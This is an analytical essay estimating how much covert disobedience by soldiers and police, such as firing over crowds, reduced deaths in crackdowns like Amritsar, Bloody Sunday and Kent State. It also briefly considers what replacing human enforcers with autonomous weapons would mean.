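# How much has hidden non-compliance by soldiers and police reduced the death toll of crackdowns?

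## What is hidden non-compliance, and how could it lower a death toll?

Governments rely on soldiers, police officers and militia members to end protests and uprisings by force, but these people do not always do what their superiors want. Some openly refuse or change sides. Others engage in hidden non-compliance, which means disobeying an order to use force while appearing to obey it. For example, when an officer orders a unit to fire on a crowd, some of its members may aim over people's heads, and fewer people may die as a result. An enforcer is any person or armed machine that carries out a crackdown.

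Hidden non-compliance is a familiar idea in writing on nonviolent resistance. In *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, a handbook for opposition movements, Gene Sharp advised them not to ask soldiers for an immediate mutiny, since mutineers can expect execution. He recommended "disguised disobedience" instead. Police can fail to find the people they are looking for, officers can neglect to relay commands, and soldiers can shoot high. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, hosted by Swarthmore College, lists 35 cases under *Deliberate inefficiency and selective noncooperation by enforcement agents*, including the wartime defence of Bulgaria's Jews against deportation. These cases show that the practice recurs, but neither source establishes how common it is or how many people it has saved. Sharp was describing what soldiers could do, and a case can enter the database only if somebody noticed the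 inefficiency and worked out that it was deliberate.

### From order to death

A death in a crackdown follows a series of steps: a ruler gives an order, officers pass it down, a unit arrives, its members fire, they aim at people, some of the bullets hit, and some of the wounded die. Each step depends on the one before, so a failure at any step prevents the deaths that would have followed, unless someone makes up for it. At every step, hidden disobedience can look the same as an innocent failure.

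| Step | Hidden non-compliance | What would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler gives the order | Subordinates hold back reports that would prompt it | Poor intelligence |
| Officers pass it down | A commander sits on the order and blames the radio | A radio that really failed |
| The unit arrives | The convoy takes the slow road | Traffic, barricades, confusion |
| Enforcers fire | One soldier holds fire while the rest of the line shoots | A jammed rifle, a blocked view, panic |
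| They aim at people | Shots go over the crowd or into the ground | Warning shots under orders |
| Bullets hit | An enforcer with orders to kill aims at the legs | Bad aim |
| The wounded die | Guards with orders to stop medics let them through | A badly run cordon |

Even when everybody obeys orders, many shots kill nobody. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* (Simas, Schram and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 35% of the rounds fired by Dallas police between 2003 and 2017 hit their target. New York officers averaged 30% when nobody shot back and 18% in gunfights. Most people who are hit survive. *Trends and patterns of deaths, injuries and intentional disabilities*, a study of the Libyan conflict from 2012 to 2017, counted 18,216 gunshot injuries, of which 4,721, or about 26%, were fatal.

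Multiplying the Dallas figure by the Libyan one gives about nine deaths per hundred aimed rounds. At that rate, a soldier who secretly fires ten rounds over the crowd instead of into it saves slightly less than one life on average. The rate in a crackdown may be different. The Dallas figure comes from police officers firing at a suspect, whereas a bullet fired into a packed square may well hit a second person if it misses the first. The chance of surviving a wound also depends on the weapon and the distance to a hospital. But whatever the exact rate, not every aimed shot kills, so it is a mistake to count every withheld shot as a life saved.

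Non-compliance higher up the chain of command has a larger effect, because a company commander who loses the order withholds the fire of the whole company, while a rifleman who fires high withholds only his own. But a missing company is far easier to notice than a badly aimed rifle, and a ruler who notices can send somebody else. In *When Do They Shoot?*, the political scientists Hundman and Parkinson suggest that military reluctance may be one reason why the Trump administration deployed federal civilian forces alongside the National Guard in Washington in June 2020. They write that turning to non-military forces in this way is the rule rather than the exception. If the replacements do the killing that the first unit avoided, which is called compensation, the first unit's restraint was real but the death toll is the same.

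People in the middle of the chain of command may also feel less need to disobey. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The other person was an actor, who received none. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that 25 of the 40 volunteers in the first experiment went all the way to 450 volts. When the volunteer only read out the test questions and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end. An officer who only forwards an order is in a similar position. But the officers Hundman and Parkinson studied also weighed their relationship with the commander who had issued the order, and what the order would do to people they were tied to by kinship, home region, class or past service.

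### Refusal, defection and restraint under orders

Open refusal means telling a superior that one will not carry out an order. Defection means openly leaving the regime's side by deserting, declaring neutrality or joining the opposition. Both are visible, and standard accounts of military behaviour focus on visible choices. In *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, Albrecht and Ohl (2016) describe three options for soldiers whom a regime orders to suppress mass unrest: they can stay in barracks or go into exile, they can fight for the challenger or attempt a coup, or they can use force to defend the regime. A conscript who stands in the firing line and shoots at the sky fits none of these options, and an observer would count him as loyal.

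Hidden non-compliance differs from open non-compliance in what the superior knows, though the act itself can be identical. A battalion can openly refuse to leave its barracks, or it can stay there and falsely report that its trucks will not start. Both have the same effect on the crowd's chances of survival, but the false report is much less risky for the battalion's officers.

Restraint under orders is easy to confuse with disobedience. A soldier who fires over a crowd because his lieutenant called for warning shots is obeying, and so is a policeman who shoots at the legs on instruction. Bullet holes high on a wall could come from either obedience or disobedience, so a historian has to know what the order was, and sometimes what was ordered at more than one rank. If a colonel tells a lieutenant to shoot into the crowd, and the lieutenant tells his men to shoot above it, only the lieutenant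 is practising hidden non-compliance. A historian who interviewed only the men would miss it.

Enforcers can also exceed their orders. Soldiers usually lack training in the restraint needed to police civilians and are bound to overreact in heated moments, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Military Dissent and Protest*. Weak supervision lets soldiers fire high, but it also lets them fire without permission. A crackdown can therefore kill as many people as it would have if everyone had followed orders, or more, even when many soldiers quietly hold back.

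Bad shooting can also lower a death toll. In *The Psychology of Agents of Repression*, the psychologist Rachel MacNair (2018) summarises the sociologist Randall Collins's work on photographs and video of riots and police violence. Collins found that a small portion of the officers present commit the violence, and that tension, fear and low competence at doing harm are common among them. Many of the others may hold back out of fear rather than mercy.

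The effect of stress on shooting accuracy depends on the person and the situation, so we can't subtract a standard allowance for fear from the missed shots and attribute the rest to conscience. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* (Ibrahim, Wittig and Herzberg, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which perceived pressure lowered accuracy by 14.8%, but it also cites evidence that novice police recruits shot about as well in their first high-stress scenario as in calm conditions.

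An estimate of how many deaths hidden non-compliance prevented has to separate deliberate misses from accidental ones, even though the difference doesn't matter to the person in the crowd. It should compare the unit's actual shooting with that of a unit that tried to follow orders but shot as badly as frightened people do. Comparing it with a unit of perfect marksmen would count every accidental miss as hidden non-compliance.

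### Why disobedience hides

Economists call situations like this principal-agent problems. One party, the principal, needs another, the agent, to do something, but the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Here the ruler is the principal and the enforcers are the agents. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied the idea to civilian control of the military, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* gives a plain summary. The agent either "works" or "shirks", and shirking includes foot-dragging as well as outright disobedience. The agent's choice depends on how likely the principal is to detect shirking and then punish it. Close monitoring makes detection more likely but costs more.

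Suppose a reluctant soldier faces ten years in prison for disobedience, and superiors notice and prove one in fifty cases of deliberately firing high. Firing high then carries an expected sentence of about ten weeks, while openly refusing the order carries the full ten years. These figures are invented, but almost any realistic ones would leave a gap, which explains why a soldier with only moderate scruples would hold back in secret and never refuse openly.

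The penalties for disobedience are heavy, and not only in dictatorships. An article in The Conversation explains that American soldiers have no "self-help remedy of disobedience" against a legal order, and a military court convicted a sergeant who refused on religious grounds to deploy to Iraq. An order to shoot peaceful demonstrators may well be illegal, and a soldier would then have a duty to refuse it. But he has to decide on the spot, without knowing whether a court will later agree with him.

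Milgram's volunteers faced no punishment for refusing, yet some still avoided open defiance by obeying "only slightly". They touched the switches gingerly and gave the briefest shock they could, which Milgram observed was easier than defiance. In a version where the experimenter phoned in his orders from elsewhere, the number of volunteers who obeyed to the end fell by about two thirds. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that distance from the experimenter was one of eight factors that influenced obedience. Open refusal can be very rare in such settings. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that of about 800 volunteers in one researcher's studies, many of which involved orders to give real shocks, 27 disobeyed, 21 of them for the sake of the other person.

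The volunteers who gave short shocks felt that they had asserted their humanity, even though, had the generator been real, they would still have been shocking someone at the voltage the experimenter demanded. Some hidden non-compliance in crackdowns presumably also eases the enforcer's conscience but does little for the victim. For example, a soldier who fires five rounds into a crowd when he could have fired ten may remember holding back.

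The opportunity for hidden non-compliance varies from one army to another. In one small Middle Eastern state, according to an analysis from the Belfer Center, commanders could monitor soldiers and punish insubordination so effectively that subordinates had little room to act on their private wishes. Hidden restraint is probably less common under such commanders, and perhaps negligible.

Concealment also makes the evidence less reliable. A soldier who hides his disobedience from his captain has usually hidden it from everyone else. He has reason to say he obeyed while the regime lasts, and to say he deliberately fired high if it falls and prosecutors investigate the shootings. Testimony is therefore likely to understate hidden disobedience before a change of regime and overstate it afterwards. Court records are biased in a different way, because they preserve the cases in which concealment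 failed.

### Lives saved and outcomes changed

Hidden restraint might reduce the number of people who die, and it might change how a crackdown ends, for instance by letting the protesters win. Either effect can occur without the other. A unit might fire over a crowd and scatter it with the noise, so that fewer people die but the regime survives. Or a unit might arrive two hours late, allowing protesters to take the ministry it was supposed to guard and bring down the government, even though few people would have died at the ministry anyway. Quiet disobedience could even raise the toll if it helps an uprising last long enough to become a civil war.

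Writers on nonviolent resistance have mostly focused on whether the ruler keeps power. Sharp argued that a dictatorship is in grave danger once it can no longer rely on police and soldiers to carry out repression, and MacNair holds that a ruler whose agents do not follow orders has lost power at that moment, before the population reacts. Neither claim includes an estimate of lives saved. We also can't infer how troops behaved from whether the leader kept power. The BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* covers 19 cases in which military leaders decided to suppress a protest movement. In 12 of them the leader lost office anyway, mostly through pressure from inside the ruling coalition.

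This now matters in practice because armed machines can do part of the enforcers' work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI removes one of the constraints on traditional weapons, the possibility that a human operator will refuse an unethical order. One of its examples is the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone that can find and attack human targets on its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the ability of security forces to refuse certain orders, as whole organisations and as individuals, has helped to keep governments tied to human values, and that automating those forces would weaken the tie.

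If soldiers who secretly fired high have saved a large share of the people their orders would have killed, replacing them with machines that never do so would mean more deaths in every crackdown. If they have saved few, the main danger of automation is the loss of open refusal and defection.

The assumption that a machine always obeys is a simplification. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI raises a state's capacity while making the ruler dependent on agents and providers. People must supply, maintain and update an automated police force, and a technician who does not want it to shoot can also falsely report a fault.

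## How can deaths that did not happen be estimated?

Nobody can count the people whom soldiers chose not to kill. An estimate has to start from the number who died and work back to the number who would have died if everyone had obeyed. The calculation uses four quantities:

- The full-compliance toll, F, is the number who would have died had every enforcer done what was ordered. A perfectly obedient force, human or automated, would inflict it.
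- The observed toll, D, is the number who did die, as far as anyone knows.
- The withheld share, q, is the fraction of F that hidden non-compliance would have prevented if nobody had made up for it.
- Compensation, c, is the fraction of the withheld killing that other enforcers then carried out.

Hidden non-compliance takes qF deaths away from the full toll, and compensation puts cqF of them back. So D = F − qF + cqF, which rearranges to:

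F = D / (1 − q(1 − c))

Suppose 100 people died and q is 0.3. If no other enforcers made up for the withheld killing, F is 100/0.7, or about 143, and the soldiers who held back saved about 43 people. The number saved is 30% of 143 because q is a share of F. If other enforcers made up for half of the withheld killing, F is about 118. If they made up for all of it, F is 100 and the restraint saved nobody.

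The formula is true by definition, but q is a share of deaths, which nobody can observe directly. At best, an investigator might learn that three soldiers in ten fired high. To get q = 0.3 from that, the investigator has to assume that deaths rise in proportion to effective fire, so that a unit that fires 30% fewer aimed bullets into a crowd kills 30% fewer people.

The formula also counts every death in D as one that the order called for, which is sometimes badly wrong. On Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, British soldiers killed thirteen civilians after a banned civil rights march in Londonderry, Northern Ireland. The army had issued every soldier a card with instructions to use minimum force and, in nearly all cases, to give a warning before firing. Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010), in *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, found that none of the people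 shot by the company responsible for the deaths posed a threat of death or serious injury, and that no soldier gave a warning. If every soldier had followed the instructions, the toll would have been close to zero. Researchers have to exclude such killings from D before using the formula.

### How wide the answer is

Now suppose a researcher knows only that q lies somewhere between 0 and 0.8. For 100 observed deaths, the full-compliance toll comes out as follows:

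| Withheld share (q) | No compensation | Half made up | All made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 118 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 167 | 100 |

In a crackdown that killed 100 people, hidden restraint could have saved anywhere from 0 to 400 others. Most of that range comes from high values of q. With no compensation, raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 deaths to F, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 167. Ruling out very high values of q is therefore much more useful than settling whether q is 0.1 or 0.2.

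Video could sometimes lower the upper bound. If footage shows 30 members of a 50-man line firing level into a crowd, at most 20 were holding back. If all 50 would have been equally deadly, q is at most 0.4 and F is at most 167. Raising the lower bound above zero is harder, since the other 20 may simply have had a blocked view.

### Why deaths do not follow fire

How soon a crowd runs away depends on the shooting. *Analytic models for active shooter incidents with civilian resistance* (2023) divides a shooting in a place with few exits into three phases. At first people are confused and don't fight, hide or run. Then they rush for the exits, which limit how fast they can leave. Once most have escaped or died, the gunman has to look for targets and his killing rate drops.

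Something like the first two phases happened at Amritsar, in British India, in April 1919, when Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer's troops fired on a crowd in a walled garden, the Jallianwala Bagh. According to the historian V. N. Datta in *The Amritsar Massacre*, an extract published in Open Magazine, people at first shouted that the firing was a bluff, then ran when those around them began to fall.

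As an invented example, suppose a crowd stays until ten people have died and then takes three minutes to clear the square. A fully obedient unit kills ten people a minute, so ten die before the crowd moves and thirty while it escapes, for a total of 40. If half the unit secretly fires high, the other half kills five a minute. Ten people still die before the crowd moves, and fifteen die during the escape, so the toll falls by less than half, to 25. A researcher who put q = 0.5 into the formula would conclude that full obedience would have killed 50 people, which is ten too many.

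Deaths also depend on when the commander stops the firing. Dyer stated that he kept firing until the crowd dispersed. According to an extract in The Tribune from Nigel Collett's biography *The Butcher of Amritsar*, he stopped only when the troops had just enough ammunition left to defend themselves on the march back. If a commander fires until the crowd disperses, every shot over the wall makes the firing last longer, and the other riflemen could do nearly all the killing that the reluctant one avoided, even without reinforcements. If he stops when only a reserve of ammunition is left, every shot over the wall leaves one fewer to fire at the crowd.

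A few willing shooters can do most of the killing. On Bloody Sunday, soldiers of the Parachute Regiment's Support Company fired over 100 rounds after entering the Bogside, a nationalist district. Based on Saville and colleagues' identifications, three of these soldiers killed at least six of the thirteen dead and may have killed ten. One of the three killed two people with a single bullet. The toll would have been noticeably lower if any of the three had secretly fired high, but not if a soldier who hit nobody had done so.

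Reluctant soldiers are unlikely to be the deadliest members of a unit, so the share of soldiers who hold their fire will tend to overstate q. For example, if two men in a ten-man squad would do 80% of the killing and the other eight would split the rest equally, five of those eight could hold their fire and q would be only 0.125.

High shots can also hit someone else. *Orders for the Guidance of the Troops* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1919), which reprinted the King's Regulations for soldiers in Ireland, warned that firing over a crowd's heads favours "the most daring and guilty" and sacrifices less daring and even innocent people. At Amritsar, bullets wounded people on the upper storeys of the houses around the garden. Modern rifles make this worse. According to the Mail & Guardian, an expert told the official commission that a bullet from the R5, which South African police used against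 striking miners at Marikana in 2012, travels up to 600 metres. Shots that hit nobody can still start a stampede. Many of the dead at Amritsar suffocated or were trampled.

Finally, if a volley fails to move a crowd, the commander may order another or send for a unit he trusts more. If the second unit is more brutal than the first would have been, c is greater than 1. With 100 deaths, q at 0.3 and c at 1.5, F is 87, so the first unit's restraint led to 13 more deaths.

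### What stands in the way of measuring the withheld share

Commanders who tell soldiers to shoot civilians rarely leave a record of the order, so researchers often cannot tell how far the soldiers departed from it. Dyer was an exception. In the testimony that Dawn reproduces, he told investigators that he intended to punish the crowd and "make a wide impression". He also agreed that he would probably have used his machine guns if the armoured cars carrying them had been able to get in, and that casualties would then have been much higher. But an order to fire does not specify a number of dead, so even with this testimony, F for Amritsar would still be a guess.

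Accounts of the same shooting can differ on whether any soldier held back. Captain Briggs, who was with Dyer at Amritsar, said that he "saw no man firing high". Lawrence College's *General Dyer* reports that some soldiers shot into the air at first, until Dyer shouted at them to fire low. Briggs may have been looking elsewhere or protecting the troops' reputation. If the second account is right, there was hidden non-compliance, but Dyer noticed it and stopped it.

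Asking the soldiers doesn't solve the problem. All but one of the soldiers whom Saville and colleagues held responsible for the Bloody Sunday casualties insisted that they had shot at gunmen or bombers, but the inquiry concluded that many had knowingly given false accounts. A soldier who had deliberately fired over people's heads would also have had a reason to lie, because the army's rules for opening fire allowed only aimed shots.

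The best-known figure that could be borrowed from another setting is a poor basis for estimating q. The American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, as *Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* summarises him, claimed that no more than 15–20% of soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Read as a withheld share, that would put q between 0.8 and 0.85, and full obedience would kill five to seven times as many people as died. But the historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's records and concluded that the systematic data collection behind the figure "appears to have been an invention", as History News Network reports. Even a sound figure would have come from soldiers facing an armed enemy, and many of these soldiers presumably held their fire because they were taking cover.

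The observed toll is uncertain too. In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues (2019) combined three lists of people killed in the protests that began in December 2018. They used capture-recapture, a method that estimates how many deaths are on none of the lists from how much the lists overlap. The fewer names the lists share, the more deaths they have probably missed. The three lists together named 104 people, and they estimated that about 117 had died by 9 April 2019. The government had confirmed 29, though its count may have stopped earlier.

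Death tolls reported for other crackdowns differ by similar amounts. For the Sudanese protests of 2013, Dahab and colleagues cite an official toll of 85 and independent figures from 170 to 230. For Nicaragua in 2018, they cite an official toll of 195 and independent figures from 317 to 450. Estimates for Amritsar run from 200 to 1,500, and published tolls for Iranian crackdowns also differ widely.

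An error in D changes the estimated number of lives saved, though not the ratio of F to D, which depends only on q and c. It can also ruin an attempt to estimate q by comparing crackdowns. If q is 0.3 and nobody compensates, a crackdown with hidden restraint kills 30% fewer people than one in which everyone obeys. Misreporting can produce a larger gap, as in Nicaragua, where the government's figure was 38–57% below the independent ones. A researcher who relied on official tolls could therefore mistake a dishonest government's undercount for restraint by the army.

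### What each kind of evidence can separate

Only a few shootings, among them Bloody Sunday and the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio, have left detailed records of individual shooters. The findings of the Bloody Sunday inquiry, published 38 years after the event, are about the best evidence of this kind. The inquiry was sure who had shot some of the casualties, named a probable shooter for others, and for a few could only narrow the possibilities to two or three soldiers. This kind of work can separate those who killed from those who did not, and it shows how unevenly the killing was spread. It reveals much less about restraint, because the inquiry investigated why soldiers shot people, and because a round that hit nobody leaves no victim for an investigator to trace it from.

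Ballistic evidence can at best identify the rifle that killed someone, which does not help identify shooters who deliberately missed. Sometimes it cannot identify even that rifle. At Marikana, police killed 34 men at two places on one afternoon. Business Report's *Marikana cops ‘won’t face charges’* quotes the commission's finding that R5 bullets tend to disintegrate inside the body, so ballistic evidence could not connect any of the shooters with any of the dead. Testimony did not supply the missing information either. According to Bruce (2015) in *Marikana*, a summary of the commission's report, the police never gave a coherent account of the killings at the second place.

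Wounds provide more information about aim. Pacific Standard's *Crossfire or Crime?* reports on the forensic anthropologist José Pablo Baraybar's study of 777 autopsy reports on victims of human rights abuses in Bosnia, Kosovo, Somaliland and Peru. A third of the gunshot wounds were to the head, nearly 40% to the trunk and 29% to the limbs. The pattern is usually the reverse in modern warfare, and Baraybar concluded that the killers had meant to kill.

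That inference is risky in a crackdown, because autopsies cover only the dead. The Sudanese lists recorded where the bullet struck for 25 of the people shot dead, and 23 of them were hit in the head, chest or abdomen. Among those shot and injured in the city of Al-Gadarif, about half were hit in the legs or thighs. The same shooters, aiming in the same way, could produce both patterns, since people tend to survive leg wounds. Dahab and colleagues said they had too little data on individual cases to infer intent. Even with complete records, a leg wound could reflect disobedience, an order to aim low or bad aim.

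The direction of a wound can help a doctor to distinguish people who were fleeing from people who were attacking. *Documentation of human rights abuses among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar* describes 63 survivors with injuries consistent with gunshots. Many had entry wounds in the back or the backs of the legs, which fits their accounts of running away. But wounds come only from shots that hit, so they can't show how many shots missed.

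The ratio of wounded to killed has the same limitation, though less obviously. *Mortality associated with use of weapons in armed conflicts* (Coupland and Meddings, 1999) reviewed wars and civilian mass shootings from 1929 to 1996. In wartime fighting, between two and thirteen people were wounded for each one killed. When gunmen fired at people who were immobilised, confined or unable to defend themselves, the ratio fell below one and sometimes to zero. On Bloody Sunday it was about 1.2, counting fifteen people injured by bullets, fragments or debris. That is lower than in any of the wartime fighting reviewed, as expected when soldiers shoot unarmed people at close range.

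Later studies make it hard to choose a normal ratio of wounded to dead. *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed in Publicly Targeted Fatal Mass Shooting Events* covers 184 American shootings with 2,084 injured and 1,342 dead, or about 1.6 wounded per death, but it leaves out shootings in which nobody died. Alruqi (2026), in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, found about 0.6 wounded per death in terrorist attacks with firearms, but cautions that missing counts of the wounded could push such ratios either way. Counts of the wounded in a crackdown would also be incomplete if protesters avoided hospitals because they feared arrest.

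Even with perfect counts and an agreed normal value, some kinds of restraint would not change the ratio of wounded to killed. Suppose a fully obedient unit would kill 20 people and wound 40, a ratio of two. If half its members fire at the sky instead, it kills 10 and wounds 20. This saves ten lives, but the ratio is still two. A high ratio might be evidence that soldiers aimed at the legs, because doing so turns deaths into injuries, but the ratio cannot be used to identify soldiers who fired over the crowd or did not fire at all.

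Rounds fired per casualty cannot show intent either, because a deliberate miss and an accidental one each add one round and no casualty. The ratio can also give a misleading estimate when the death toll is unknown. Nobody in authority counted the dead at Amritsar. Dyer, whose troops had fired 1,650 rounds, estimated 200 to 300 deaths by assuming one for every six shots, a rule from his wartime experience in France. Datta thought around 700 deaths was not improbable for a crowd packed into a confined space, which would mean one death for every two or three rounds.

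The most promising approach is to compare units that received the same order. If two similar companies face similar crowds and one kills far fewer people, something other than the order explains the difference. Bloody Sunday does not offer such a comparison because the soldiers who showed restraint and those who killed had different tasks. Soldiers of the Royal Green Jackets were holding a barrier against rioters and, in the inquiry's judgement, acted with restraint, using rubber bullets and a water cannon. The paratroopers who did the killing had gone into the Bogside to make arrests.

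Amritsar comes closer to allowing a comparison. Dyer placed Gurkha soldiers to the left of the entrance and Baluchis to the right, and both groups fired on the same crowd at the same command. If someone had recorded the rounds fired and the casualties on each side, the two groups could be compared. That comparison still could not have separated the soldiers' mercy from their marksmanship or from the density of the crowd on each side of the garden.

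### What an ideal study would need

An ideal study would need the order as each rank received it, including any instructions on when to stop. It would need a count of the rounds each enforcer fired, video of where he pointed his weapon, and his scores from stressful training exercises, to show how often he misses when he is trying to hit. Interviewers would have to question the soldiers in private, guarantee that nobody would punish them for shooting or refusing to shoot, and check their answers against the video. The study would also need several independent lists of casualties, including the lightly wounded, with the time and place of each. To measure compensation by other units, researchers would have to follow events after the first unit stopped firing, because a second unit might do the killing an hour later or the next morning.

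Researchers would also need some reason to think that the units they compared had not been chosen for their obedience. They cannot order soldiers to shoot at randomly selected crowds. The nearest substitute is a duty roster written before anyone knew there would be a protest, so that the company on call was there by chance. The study would also have to cover many crackdowns, since a difference between two companies on one afternoon could be due to a nervous sergeant or a locked gate.

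## What do records of individual shooters show?

On 4 May 1970, soldiers of the Ohio National Guard, a part-time state force, shot thirteen students at Kent State University, killing four. Investigators questioned the men who had fired, and by the usual account many of them had shot into the air or the ground. This makes Kent State an obvious case for estimating what share of the shooters held back, although the number of dead and wounded does not fit the most lenient accounts of where they aimed, and historians still dispute whether anyone ordered them to shoot.

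### Kent State, 4 May 1970

The students were protesting against the American invasion of Cambodia and the Guard's presence on their campus. Shortly before noon, General Robert Canterbury decided to disperse them. His men loaded their rifles, fired tear gas and drove the crowd over Blanket Hill, then got stuck for about ten minutes on a fenced practice field while students threw stones at them. Some guardsmen knelt and pointed their rifles but did not fire. The troops then climbed back up the hill. At the top, 28 of the more than 70 guardsmen turned suddenly and fired between 61 and 67 shots in 13 seconds, according to Lewis and Hensley's *The May 4 Shootings at Kent State University*.

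The Scranton Commission, the presidential inquiry into campus unrest, found that 61 shots were fired at Kent State, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Commission Asks Ban on Live Ammo* (1970). In that count, 25 men fired 55 rounds from M-1 rifles, two fired five rounds from .45 pistols and one fired a shotgun once. The National Park Service's *May 4, 1970, Kent State Shootings Site* gives a total of 67 shots.

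Lewis and Hensley give the distance and wounds of every victim, including survivors, which is rare for a crackdown. The dead stood roughly 270 to 390 feet from the Guard, and the wounded 60 to almost 750 feet away. The most serious wound was to the head or neck in three victims, the trunk in six and a limb in four. If the men who fired towards the students had mostly aimed low to spare them, there should be more leg wounds. About 31% of those hit died, close to the 26% in the Libyan study.

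### Testing the guardsmen's accounts

Lewis and Hensley write that many guardsmen fired into the air or the ground and that "a small portion fired directly into the crowd", but they don't say how many did either. One widely repeated tally counts only three shots into the crowd, all from pistols. Three bullets can't have hit thirteen people scattered over hundreds of feet, two of whom had wounds in two places. Even if each bullet hit a different student, the other ten must have been hit by rounds that the tally counts as fired into the air or the ground.

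The bullets that hit people were only some of those that travelled at body height. Thomas's *Blood of Isaac*, a book harshly critical of the Guard, describes other bullets kicking up dirt, hitting a tree, shattering car windows and piercing car doors.

The later criminal case provides another check. Leszcz (1997), in *Department of Justice May 4 Investigation records*, lists a memorandum of August 1973 that proposed felony charges against five guardsmen and misdemeanour charges against three more. If only those five had fired at people, each as often as the average shooter, they would have fired about eleven rounds, but thirteen people were hit. All eight would have fired about seventeen, and three in four of those rounds would have had to hit somebody. That is hard to believe, because the Michigan Daily's *Commission hits students, Guard at Kent* (1970) puts eleven of the thirteen victims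 76 to 250 yards away. Either these men fired much more than their share or, more probably, others also fired towards the students. The prosecutors were choosing cases they thought they could prove, so their list was never a full count. The judge dismissed the case mid-trial because he found it too weak.

A guardsman whose bullet hit a student may have told the truth about where he aimed, because a round fired into the ground can bounce, and some of the men may not have aimed at all. Donald Mackenzie, the victim farthest from the guardsmen, told an investigator in the *Affidavit of Donald S. Mackenzie* that he saw a guardsman turn and fire a rifle from the hip. A man who fired like that could honestly say that he had aimed at nobody. Fatigue would have made the shooting less accurate. Thomas quotes a guardsman who had slept about five and a half hours out of the previous 72. Exhausted men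 shooting from the hip would send some rounds high without meaning to spare anyone.

On the day of the shootings, before anyone had much time to prepare a story, Guard officers tried to find out who had fired where. According to Thomas, Canterbury told a lieutenant to ask each man, but many were close to tears and the lieutenant thought they could not take the questions. A chaplain asked the first man he approached whether he had fired up or down. "Right down the gulley", the man replied, and the chaplain thought he seemed glad. Captain Raymond Srp was not sure he believed his jeep driver, who admitted firing his pistol but said he had fired over the students' heads.

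Later statements by guardsmen deserve less trust. In The New York Review of Books, the journalist I. F. Stone quoted a Justice Department summary of the FBI's findings, which gave reason to believe guardsmen had invented the claim that students endangered their lives. A source on the Scranton Commission told Stone that about thirty guardsmen had described the danger in virtually identical phrases. Six others, including Srp, said there had been no such danger. One guardsman, a 23-year-old machinist whom reporters did not name, said he had fired indiscriminately into the crowd and the men had afterwards agreed on a story. His account is more credible than most because it incriminated him, though anonymity reduced his risk.

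The men may have lied about where they fired as well as about the danger, because a guardsman who feared a murder charge had as much reason to say that he had shot into the air as to say that he had shot in self-defence. The FBI also concluded that at least two guardsmen who denied firing had probably fired.

After a shooting ten days later at Jackson State College in Mississippi, city policemen denied having fired. But Stone reports that the state highway patrol had secretly kept some of the city policemen's shell casings, and when the FBI traced them, at least three of the policemen admitted shooting. Without the casings, a researcher might have counted those three among the officers who held their fire.

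At Kent State, investigators could not link bullets to shooters in this way. Thomas reports in *Kenfour* that the guardsmen had signed out their rifles on a lined pad, which vanished at about the time the FBI took custody of some of the weapons. Without it, nobody could prove which man had carried which rifle. According to Leszcz's list, the Justice Department was still asking the FBI in April 1974 to interview two guardsmen about the issuing of weapons, which suggests that the problem lasted for years.

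### A range for the withheld share

This calculation assumes that all 28 shooters had been told to fire at the students, whether or not there was an order. The shooting lasted 13 seconds, so hardly anyone had time to make up for another man's high shots. Compensation was therefore close to zero, and the formula reduces to F = D / (1 − q). If deaths rise in proportion to the rounds fired towards people, q is the share of the 61 rounds that went elsewhere.

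Nobody counted the rounds fired towards the students, but the casualties allow an estimate. If a fraction h of those rounds hit somebody, and each of the 13 victims took one bullet, then there were 13/h of them. The Dallas police hit rate of 35% gives 37 rounds. On Bloody Sunday, an actual crackdown, soldiers fired over 100 rounds and killed or injured 28 people, a rate of at most 28%, which would mean at least 46 rounds at Kent State. The New York rate for gunfights, 18%, would require 72 rounds, which is more than the Guard fired and so implies no restraint.

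| Assumption | Rounds towards students | Withheld share (q) | Full-compliance toll (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only three pistol shots went into the crowd | 3 | 0.95 | 81 |
| Every round fired towards students hit one | 13 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Dallas police hit rate | 37 | 0.39 | 7 |
| Bloody Sunday hit rate | 46 | 0.25 | 5 |
| All rounds went towards students | 61 | 0 | 4 |

The casualties rule out the three-shot tally's implication that restraint saved 77 people. Even in the second row, which assumes perfect shooting at long range, the toll under full obedience is less than a quarter of what the tally implies. That limit would be slightly higher if a single bullet hit two people. Using 67 rounds instead of 61 raises the estimate of F by about a tenth in every row above the bottom one.

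The most plausible values of q lie between 0 and about 0.4, so restraint by the men who fired saved between zero and three lives. The Bloody Sunday rate is probably a better guide than the Dallas one, since it comes from soldiers shooting at civilians in the open. But if some of the soldiers in Londonderry also missed on purpose, aimed fire is deadlier than their record suggests, and q at Kent State was higher. With numbers this small, a saving of one or two lives would be impossible to distinguish from chance in a single shooting. Mackenzie's neck wound, for example, could have been a fifth death if the bullet had struck a few inches away.

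The answer depends much more on whether the men who did not fire were disobeying an order than on how many bullets went over the students' heads. If all of them had also received an order to shoot, and would have been as deadly as the 28, the full-compliance toll would be at least two and a half times as high as for the 28 alone. It would range from about 10 (q = 0.6), if every round fired went towards the students, to 47 (q = 0.91), if only thirteen did.

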